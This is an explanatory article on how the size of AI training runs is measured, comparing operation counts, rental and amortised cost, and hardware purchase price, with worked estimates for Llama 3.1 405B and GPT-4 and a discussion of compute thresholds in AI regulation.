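# Measuring AI Training Runs: Operations, Dollars and the Price of Hardware

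## What is being measured: operations, cost of a run and price of hardware

A training run is the computation that turns a body of data into a working AI model. The largest runs occupy buildings full of specialised chips for months. Many people outside the companies need to know how big a run is, including legislators who want a rule to bind only the biggest developers, diplomats who draft limits on future systems, and forecasters who write questions about when AI will reach some milestone. They can count the arithmetic operations the chips perform, add up what the run costs, or look at the price or speed of the hardware. A run that is enormous on one of these measures can be ordinary on another, so the choice of measure determines which developers a rule covers and how a forecast resolves.

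### Inside a training run

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. A big model has hundreds of billions of them. They start out close to random, so the first outputs are gibberish. Training then repeats one cycle a vast number of times: the model processes some data, software measures how far the output is from the right answer, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the data is mostly text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. Processing each token requires arithmetic with all the parameters in some designs, and with only a small share, called the active parameters, in others. Training on trillions of tokens therefore takes a very large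 number of arithmetic operations.

Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first designed for computer graphics. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, often appear in estimates of training runs. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A cluster is a large number of accelerators, connected by a fast network, that work on one job.

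Pretraining is the first phase of a run and normally the largest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and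 behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. For years post-training took so little computation that people often left it out of the count. Reasoning models, which OpenAI began to release in 2024, have made that omission matter more.

Where a run begins and ends isn't obvious, because developers also try out ideas on small models, start runs that crash, and abandon versions that disappoint. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, published estimates of "training compute" typically cover only the pretraining part of that run, and the field has no agreed standard for measuring it. These estimates can leave out a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues report that most of AI companies' spending on computing goes to research and development. Inference, the use of the finished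 model, also falls outside the training run. One answer takes very little computation, but answers to hundreds of millions of users can eventually take more in total than training did.

### Counting operations

The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. "Floating-point" refers to how computers store numbers that are not whole, as a string of digits plus a marker for where the decimal point goes.

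Sources differ on how to count some operations. Our World in Data counts a division as one operation too, whereas a teaching slide, Netlib's *Terms*, counts a division as four and a logarithm as eight. This difference matters little for AI, because training consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Two other conventions matter more. Many chips fuse a multiplication and the addition after it into one step, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, counts that step as two FLOP, in line with how chipmakers state speed. Chips can also store a number in 32 bits, or in 16 or 8 if a rougher value will do, and rougher arithmetic is faster. Epoch AI does not adjust its counts for this, and the *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also recommends counting every operation the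 same whatever its precision. Two runs with identical counts can therefore occupy the same chips for quite different lengths of time.

The totals are too long to write out, so people use powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large. (Some authors write these as 1e25 and 1e26.) The exponents differ by only one, which misleads people about the size of the gap. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is five times the first number but only half the second. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation per second without a break, they would need about 40 million years to reach 10^25 operations and about 400 million to reach 10^26.

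The figures 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP recur in AI law, and both are within the range of real models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the first model above 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found more than thirty. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. They estimated that training compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year, or tenfold in roughly seventeen months.

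### Operations per second

FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. FLOP measures the total number of operations performed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares FLOP/s to a car's speed and FLOP to the distance it has driven. A slower cluster can therefore perform more operations than a faster one if it runs for long enough.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and two chips do the same work in half the time. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week takes about 53,000 chips, and 10^26 takes about 530,000. Real runs need more chips, because each spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers call the share of top speed achieved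 utilisation, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs.

The abbreviations are easy to confuse. Many writers use "FLOPs", with a small s, as the plural of FLOP, while many others use "FLOPS", with a capital S, for operations per second. The two sound identical, and a careless editor can turn one into the other in print. Suppose the human brain performs 10^16 operations per second (estimates vary a great deal). GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 operations to train. Dividing this total by the brain's speed gives ten million seconds, so a single brain at that speed would do the same arithmetic in about four months. A reader who saw both figures given in "flops" could wrongly conclude that GPT-3 needed ten million brains. Heim and Koessler advise writing "FLOP" for the quantity, plural included, much as a physicist writes 5 m for five metres. Using FLOP/s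 for speed then removes the ambiguity.

### Four quantities

The lorry comparison also applies to money. Suppose a haulage firm buys a lorry for $150,000 and expects to get 1,500 working days from it. For a three-day delivery, a customer hiring the lorry at $180 a day would pay $540. The firm would calculate its own vehicle cost for the job as three days' share of the purchase price, or $300. The full $150,000 is spread over all 1,500 expected working days, so it isn't the cost of this delivery.

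A training run has the same set of figures:

- Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model. It corresponds to the distance driven.
- Rental cost is the number of chip-hours (one chip for one hour) multiplied by the market price of a chip-hour.
- Amortised cost is the part of the hardware's purchase price that belongs to this run, in proportion to the share of the hardware's working life that the run uses up.
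- Purchase price is what it costs to buy all the hardware the run uses, whatever else that hardware does before and after.

Rental cost is usually higher than amortised cost because the owner has to cover electricity, buildings and idle weeks and make a profit. Both depend on assumptions about prices or lifetimes, as the GPT-4 example will show. The purchase price of the hardware is much higher than either.

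In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated what training runs of these two sizes cost. He assumed H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of top speed. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 34.7 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million, and 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth of that. Adding 50% for bugs and cluster failures raised his estimates to about $104 million and $10.4 million. For the older A100, at 80 cents an hour, his estimate for 10^26 FLOP before that allowance was $119 million, about 70% more than for the H100 in the same year. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubles about every 2.1 years, so a dollar limit that matches an operations limit when it is written will allow more operations in later years.

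The purchase price of the hardware depends on how many chips a run uses at once. Clark's 34.7 million chip-hours could come from 10,000 chips running for about 145 days, or from 100,000 chips running for about two weeks. If the chips work equally well in both cases, the training compute and the rental bill are the same. But at a round $30,000 per chip, the hardware costs $300 million in the first case and $3 billion in the second. Someone who knew only the purchase price would think the second run was ten times bigger, though it did the same amount of computation in a tenth of the time. After the run, the chips go on to other jobs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much capacity leading developers use for research, training and inference, all of which can draw on the same stock of chips.

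A company's whole budget for a model differs from all four, because it can include salaries and data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that data alone can make the budget and the compute diverge. Text generated by another model is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while text written by people is expensive and takes none. A developer could therefore change the mix to stay under a limit on dollars or operations.

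### Why regulators count operations

Regulators have mostly used compute thresholds to trigger extra duties, which apply when training takes more than a set number of operations. More training compute has tended to give more capable models, and researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between pretraining compute and the size of a model's errors in predicting text. Developers also have to reserve chips and money in advance, so they can estimate the count before there is a finished model to test, and usually before training starts. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. The largest training runs also cost so much that few developers attempt them, which keeps universities and small firms below the thresholds. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*,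 a study for the European Commission's research centre, thought such thresholds most useful for picking out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Even the Frontier Model Forum describes compute as a stand-in until better measures of capability mature. How good a stand-in it is has been disputed since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Such disclosures are rare because AI companies usually keep the number secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it from whatever else a developer has published about the model or the chips.

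## Llama 3.1 405B: estimating training compute in two ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a language model that Meta released in July 2024. Newer models have overtaken it, but it is still one of the best for learning how to estimate training compute, because Meta disclosed nearly everything an estimate needs. According to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100 chips. Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives the chip time as 30.84 million H100-hours. Training compute can be estimated from the model's size and the amount of data, or from the type of chip and the hours used. Both estimates can be checked against Meta's published total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

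### From parameters and tokens

Most parameters in a language model are weights. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The full computation from input to prediction is called the forward pass.

Learning requires a backward pass as well, in which the software works out how to change each parameter. It goes through the model's layers in reverse order and does two calculations at each one. One finds how much each weight contributed to the error. The other finds how much the layer's inputs contributed, because the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass did, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, and the total is six:

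training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which rounds to Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25. Each parameter takes part in about 94 trillion operations over the run. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing to this total, because the software does it only once per batch, and Meta's batches grew to 16 million tokens.

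Meta set a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP before it trained the model. To learn how best to divide a budget between parameters and tokens, it trained many small models, each on 10^22 FLOP or less. From the results, it estimated that the best split was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it then chose.

### From chips and hours

An estimate can also start from the hardware:

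training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Meta disclosed the chip-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic in a benchmarking guide for this model. Meta measured utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of the run, so 40% is a fair round figure.

The 30.84 million chip-hours equal 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time, and 40% of that is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If all 16,384 chips had worked throughout, the run would have lasted about 78 days.

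Meta measured 43% utilisation with 8,192 chips. Utilisation fell to 41% with 16,384 chips because Meta kept the total batch the same, so each group of chips had less to process. It fell again, to 38%, when Meta trained on very long sequences of text.

### Why the answers differ by 16%

The hardware-based result is about 16% higher than the parameter-based one. Some of the difference comes from lost time. Meta's utilisation figures cover only the time when training is in progress, but a large run stops often. Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and traced most of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. One broken chip could force the entire job to restart. Meta still achieved more than 90% effective training time. If the reported chip-hours include the idle periods, subtracting a tenth lowers the hardware-based result to just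 under 4.0 × 10^25.

The parameter formula also omits the work of attention, the step in which a language model compares the tokens in a passage with one another. These comparisons multiply tokens' values by other tokens' values, not by parameters, so the six operations per parameter don't cover them. Nvidia puts the work for one sequence of 8,192 tokens at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP, 9% more than the formula's 1.99 × 10^16. Nvidia's figure implies about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole run. This is probably an upper figure, because a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, and software can skip the other half of the comparisons, which would halve the extra work.

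After both corrections, the two estimates are nearly the same: 4.0 × 10^25 operations from the hardware and 4.0 to 4.1 × 10^25 from the parameters. Some of that agreement may be luck, because changing the assumed utilisation by two percentage points changes the hardware estimate by 5%, and the chip-hours may include post-training, whereas Meta's published total covers only pretraining.

Even the uncorrected results are within the 30% margin of error that the EU allows. A regulator can check one method against the other, and Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two as a possible way to verify a developer's declaration. A company that understated its training tokens would also have to explain why it used more chip-hours than that number of tokens would require.

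### Errors in the parameter-based estimate

Sparse models can produce the largest mistakes. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters belong to separate groups (the "experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them, so the formula should count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes one such model, Trinity Large, in its table of compute estimates. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who put all 400 billion into the formula would get 4.1 × 10^25 and conclude that the run used slightly more compute than Llama 3.1 405B's, when it used about one twenty-ninth as much. The same table lists Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Trinity Large, because it was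 trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Repeated data causes errors in the other direction. Developers sometimes train on the same dataset several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Three epochs on 5 trillion tokens take as much computation as one epoch on 15 trillion, so someone who knows only the dataset's size would get a third of the true figure. Where a developer gives the batch size and the number of training steps, multiplying them gives the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Epoch AI does this for the original Transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. That took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B took some five million times as much.

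Leaving out attention matters more for long sequences, because the number of attention operations per token grows in proportion to sequence length. At 131,072 tokens, the longest sequences Meta used, attention takes sixteen times as many operations per token as at 8,192, which is comparable to everything the formula counts. Meta therefore put off the long sequences until late in pretraining and used about 800 billion tokens for that stage, so the effect on the run's total is probably a few percent. A model trained mostly on long documents would need a separate count of attention. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. By Nvidia's figures, leaving out attention alone exceeds that limit for Llama 3.1 405B.

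Whether recomputed operations count as training compute is partly a matter of definition. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Developers can instead discard them and recalculate them when needed, which is called gradient checkpointing. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out the extra operations because they save memory but don't make the model more capable. The parameter formula leaves them out automatically, and so does a hardware-based estimate if its utilisation figure counts only the operations the model requires, as Meta's does. An estimate that counts everything the chips do can be a third higher for the same model. Recomputation doesn't explain much of Llama's 16%, because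 Meta found enough memory to avoid it for sequences of 8,192 tokens.

### Errors in the hardware-based estimate

Few developers publish their utilisation, so outsiders usually guess it. The typical range of 30 to 50% would put Llama 3.1 405B's training compute between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A guess can be much further off, as with the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. Meta reports 7.0 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion one. At 40% utilisation, these come to 1.0 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures for the Llama 3 models of these sizes are 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23, so the chip-hour estimate is almost 60% too high for the larger model and nearly three times too high for the smaller. Perhaps the smaller runs used their chips less efficiently, or perhaps the hours include work other than pretraining. An outsider with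 only the chip-hours would have placed the 70-billion model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when it was well below.

An estimate can also use the wrong number of chips. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s, but the run used at most 16,384 of them, so counting the whole cluster would raise the estimate by nearly 50%. A larger error is possible for a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of autumn 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* at one point describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, but also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying more than 100,000 GPUs. Each rack of that type holds 72 GPUs, so taking "racks" literally would overestimate the number of GPUs by a factor of about 72.

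The estimate from chip-hours also depends on the number format. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Meta trained in a 16-bit format. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40% utilisation would give 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the same chip-hours, twice the right answer. The parameter formula avoids this error.

For older models, estimators often have to guess the number format. OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of work on Nvidia's V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. MedBERT, a medical model, took a week to train on one V100. Its developers reported neither the format nor whether they had used the chip's faster circuits, and Epoch AI reckons that these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of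 four.

For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from the model and its data whenever it has the details. The Frontier Model Forum also calls that approach more precise. However, it accepts hardware-based estimates and suggests that companies may start with them to identify models near a threshold.

### Estimating models that developers keep secret

The notes to Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP show what kinds of evidence outsiders use.

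| Main evidence | Example | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Training time, available hardware and company statements | Grok-2 (xAI) | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Cost of training, divided by a cloud company's prices | Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The developer's comparison with another model | Inflection-2.5 (Inflection) | 1.0 × 10^25 |
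| Scores on benchmark tests | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Some estimates of training compute rest on thin evidence. Inflection said that its model took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because Inflection had reported that amount for an earlier model, which the new one outperformed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main evidence was a comment from Anthropic that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so Epoch AI could only place the run between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

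To estimate training compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then takes the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed and reads the corresponding compute off each curve. The final estimate is the median of the results.

Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the known figure. An error of a factor of 2.2 can easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

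The method also has a bias that grows with time. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computation, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the computation used to train a newer one. Epoch AI tried to limit this by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because that model came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models, which can raise their scores by doing more computation while they answer. Outsiders' estimates for Anthropic's Claude models later turned out to be too high.

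Guessing from a model's place in a series is no safer, because a new version may take less compute than the last. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, counting only the final training runs. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more.

### How wide the error ranges are

Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three labels, each standing for a 90% confidence interval. A "confident" figure should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" figure to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of about 31. For an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "confident" means between 1 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25. "Likely" means between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^26, a range that includes both of the thresholds common in AI law. "Speculative" means between about 10^24 and 9 × 10^26.

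A hardware-based estimate can still qualify as "confident" when utilisation is the only unknown, because utilisation usually falls within a comparatively narrow range. Records become speculative when the underlying facts are vague. Epoch AI mentions developers who say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data items, and it sometimes has to use leaks. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record because the estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

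With this much uncertainty, a list of models above a threshold can't be exact. Besides the models it put above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI named 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out.

### The largest known runs

Epoch AI's list stops in the middle of 2025. The largest run on it with a numerical estimate is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about twelve times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Next are Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative, and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. In a separate summary, Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

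GPT-6 Astra has probably passed that. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or 10^27, which would be twice Grok 4's total. As a rough check using the hardware formula, 100,000 chips each working at the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta got from its H100s would have taken about 290 days to perform 10^27 operations. OpenAI used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are several times faster, so a run of a few months could have reached that total. But confirming the figure from the chip count would require knowing how long the run lasted.

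Hardware for much larger runs already exists. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If all its chips worked on one job as efficiently as Meta's did, they could repeat the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B in about 18 hours. But a data centre's owner may rent chips to others, so its total capacity is only an upper limit on what the owner uses there. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity a developer owns from the capacity it uses.

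## GPT-4: the cost of a run against the price of its hardware

The hardware on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, and the training run cost about $40 million. Both estimates come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI and Stanford University that the team has since revised. The $800 million is the purchase price of the whole cluster, while the $40 million covers the value the cluster lost during the run, plus electricity. A news story could give either number as the cost of GPT-4.

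### How Cottier and colleagues estimate cost

The team collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental. They applied these to 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and estimated costs in three ways.

The preferred method adds the hardware's loss of value during the final training run to the cost of electricity. The hardware cost starts with the price of the accelerator chips. Including the rest of the server, with its ordinary processors, memory and links between chips, multiplies that price by about 1.64, and the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23. A working cluster therefore costs about twice as much as its accelerators.

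Cottier and colleagues then work out how much of that value a run uses up. They assume that hardware loses value because newer chips do more per dollar, and that it does so at a steady rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a chip is worth 72% of its original price after one year and about 52% after two. Their formula for the hardware part of the cost is:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start of training × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

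In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the share of its starting value that a chip would lose in a year at its initial rate of decline. The actual loss over a year is 28%, because the decline slows as the value falls, but the difference is small for a run of a few months. The formula uses chip-hours because outsiders can estimate them more often than they can find both the number of chips and the length of the run.

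The team calculates the cost of electricity by multiplying chip-hours by power draw and the industrial price of electricity, with an allowance for cooling. On average, the accelerators make up 44% of the combined hardware and energy cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

The cloud-price method is much simpler. It calculates what renting the chips would have cost at a cloud company's prices at the time. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, and Cottier and colleagues consider them too high for leading developers, most of whom own their hardware or have private deals. This is even though they had already tried to correct for discounts by using the price for a three-year commitment, because they had found that cloud companies will negotiate well below their public prices.

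The most detailed method covers the whole development of a model, including staff. The team applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra of 2023, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Staff account for 29 to 49% of the total cost, hardware for 47 to 64% and energy for 2 to 6%. The staff figures are uncertain. For GPT-4, OpenAI listed 284 contributors, and the team had to guess how much of their time each had spent on it (typically a fifth) and what they earned (typically $330,000 a year, including shares). Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google listed 941 contributors. This method puts GPT-4's hardware cost at $90 million because it includes the experiments that the $40 million figure leaves out.

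Two developers had published enough data to check the estimates. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, whereas the cloud-price method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, the project's grant and energy records imply a cost of about $1.2 million, between the cloud-price estimate of $2 million and the amortised estimate of under $1 million. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, so the amortised estimate of $40 million for GPT-4 may also be too low.

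### Why the two GPT-4 figures differ by a factor of twenty

The relationship between the measures is easiest to see if hardware loses its value evenly over its working life:

purchase price = chips × price per chip

amortised cost = purchase price × (length of run ÷ working life)

rental cost = chips × length of run × price per chip-hour

If hardware lasts four years, a 90-day run uses 90 of its 1,461 days, so the run accounts for about 6% of the purchase price. For an $800 million cluster, that is $49 million.

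Cottier and colleagues get a somewhat lower figure because they assign a lower cost to older chips. Suppose GPT-4 trained for 90 days on A100s. Those chips went on sale in May 2020, and the team allows three months for delivery. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the hardware would have been about a year and three-quarters old when the run began. By then, $800 million of hardware would have been worth about $455 million. At the team's rate of depreciation, it would lose 8% of that value over 90 days, or $36 million. Electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

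A 90-day run accounts for 4% of the hardware's purchase price if the chips last six years, and 8% if they last three. For any plausible lifetime, the run costs far less than the hardware, because training one model takes up only a small part of a cluster's life. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware cost ten to a hundred times as much as the run across the models they studied.

The gap is also larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. For models trained on GPUs, the team gives a 90% range of 0.5 to 2 times the estimate for purchase price and 0.3 to 4 times for amortised cost. These ranges put the price of GPT-4's hardware between $400 million and $1.6 billion, and the cost of the run between $12 million and $160 million.

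Gemini Ultra's estimated amortised cost was $30 million. The range is wider, at 0.2 to 5 times that estimate, because it was trained on Google's TPUs. The study shows the purchase price of the model's hardware only as a point on a chart.

### Two developers with the same chips

Suppose two developers each buy 10,000 H100s for $300 million. One trains a model for 20 days and the other for 200 days, both at 40% utilisation. Each cluster performs about 3.4 × 10^23 operations a day.

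| | 20-day run | 200-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the chips | $300 million | $300 million |
| Chip-hours | 4.8 million | 48 million |
| Training compute | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Amortised cost of the chips, over four years | $4 million | $41 million |

The longer run takes ten times as much computation as the shorter one. It passes 10^25 FLOP on its thirtieth day and ends at almost seven times that amount, while the shorter run never reaches it. No limit on the price of hardware could separate the two. A rule that applied to developers with more than $250 million of hardware would cover both runs, and a rule set at $350 million would cover neither.

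The purchase price of the hardware is the same however long the training run lasts. Amortised cost and rental cost rise with the length of the run, as training compute does, so for a given type of chip they increase in step with the number of operations.

The price in this example covers only the chips. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a single card in July 2026, excluding the server. Adding servers and a network would raise each developer's $300 million to about $600 million, based on the multipliers that Cottier and colleagues use. A legal definition of "hardware cost" would have to specify whether servers and networking are included.

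### Other problems with the purchase price

Developers use the same chips for one job after another, so the price of the chips can also be counted several times. If the developer with the 20-day run trained five models in a row and reported the hardware price for each, the total would be $1.5 billion for chips that cost $300 million.

Many developers also rent hardware, in which case the purchase appears in a cloud company's accounts and the developer may spend nothing on chips. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of data-centre contracts, includes an HSBC estimate for deals in which SpaceX supplies computing to Anthropic and Google, so even Google, which designs its own accelerators, takes some capacity from others. Developers can also sublet servers they have rented. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (December 2026) reports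 that brokers suspect some start-ups have committed to more servers than they can use. If one developer sublets to another, it is unclear whose hardware spending should count toward the model that the second one trains.

Google's TPUs pose a different problem because Google makes them mostly for its own use. It had never sold one when Cottier and colleagues did their study, so they had no purchase price to use. They estimated that the TPU v4, announced in 2021, cost about $2,200 to manufacture, and that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. The manufacturing figure leaves out Google's research and development, while the GPU price includes a chipmaker's profit. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. A rule based on the price of hardware would have to specify whether Google should report its own costs or what a rival would have paid for equivalent GPUs, and the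 two estimates differ by a factor of more than five.

Like any dollar limit, a limit on hardware spending would loosen over time, because newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Cottier and colleagues list a price of $11,458 for Nvidia's V100 in 2018, when $300 million would have bought about 26,000 of them, with a combined top speed of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The same sum buys H100s, at $30,000 each, with a combined top speed of 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, three times as much.

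### What hardware spending is good for

A large advantage of hardware spending is that outsiders can see it. Listed companies report their capital spending every quarter and suppliers report their sales, whereas the number of chips in a particular run and its start and end dates are usually secret. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a collection of data and analysis updated in November 2026, includes a database that uses such company reports to estimate how many AI chips companies have bought and how much computing power the chips provide. The up-front investment is also most of what a data centre costs. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site takes $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

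For the same reason, purchase price is easier to estimate than amortised cost. It depends only on the number of chips and the price of each. For GPU-trained models, Cottier and colleagues give a narrower range for the purchase price (a factor of two in either direction) than for the amortised cost (a factor of three or four).

Spending on hardware also indicates what a developer could do next. The developer with the 20-day run could immediately start a 200-day run without buying more chips, and an official who looked only at its finished models would have no warning. Cottier and colleagues recommend using purchase price to judge how much capital a newcomer needs and how much money a developer is risking, and amortised cost to judge the economics of training and using models over a longer period. In 2023 the US government adopted a limit on the speed of a cluster alongside its threshold for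 training runs. This limit is also aimed at what a developer could do, and it is not affected by changing prices.

A company's accounts are a poor guide to the size of a single training run. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That bill covers research, training and serving customers, so it is only a loose upper limit on what Anthropic spent on any one run in those months.

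### Chip-hour prices in late 2026

A run's rental cost can be calculated from just its chip-hours and a market price, but the result depends on which market price is used. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions at specialised AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, one of these specialised companies, had raised its price for an H100 without a long-term contract from $3.85 to $4.50 at the start of that month, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Customers who had committed earlier paid less. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the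 previous October.

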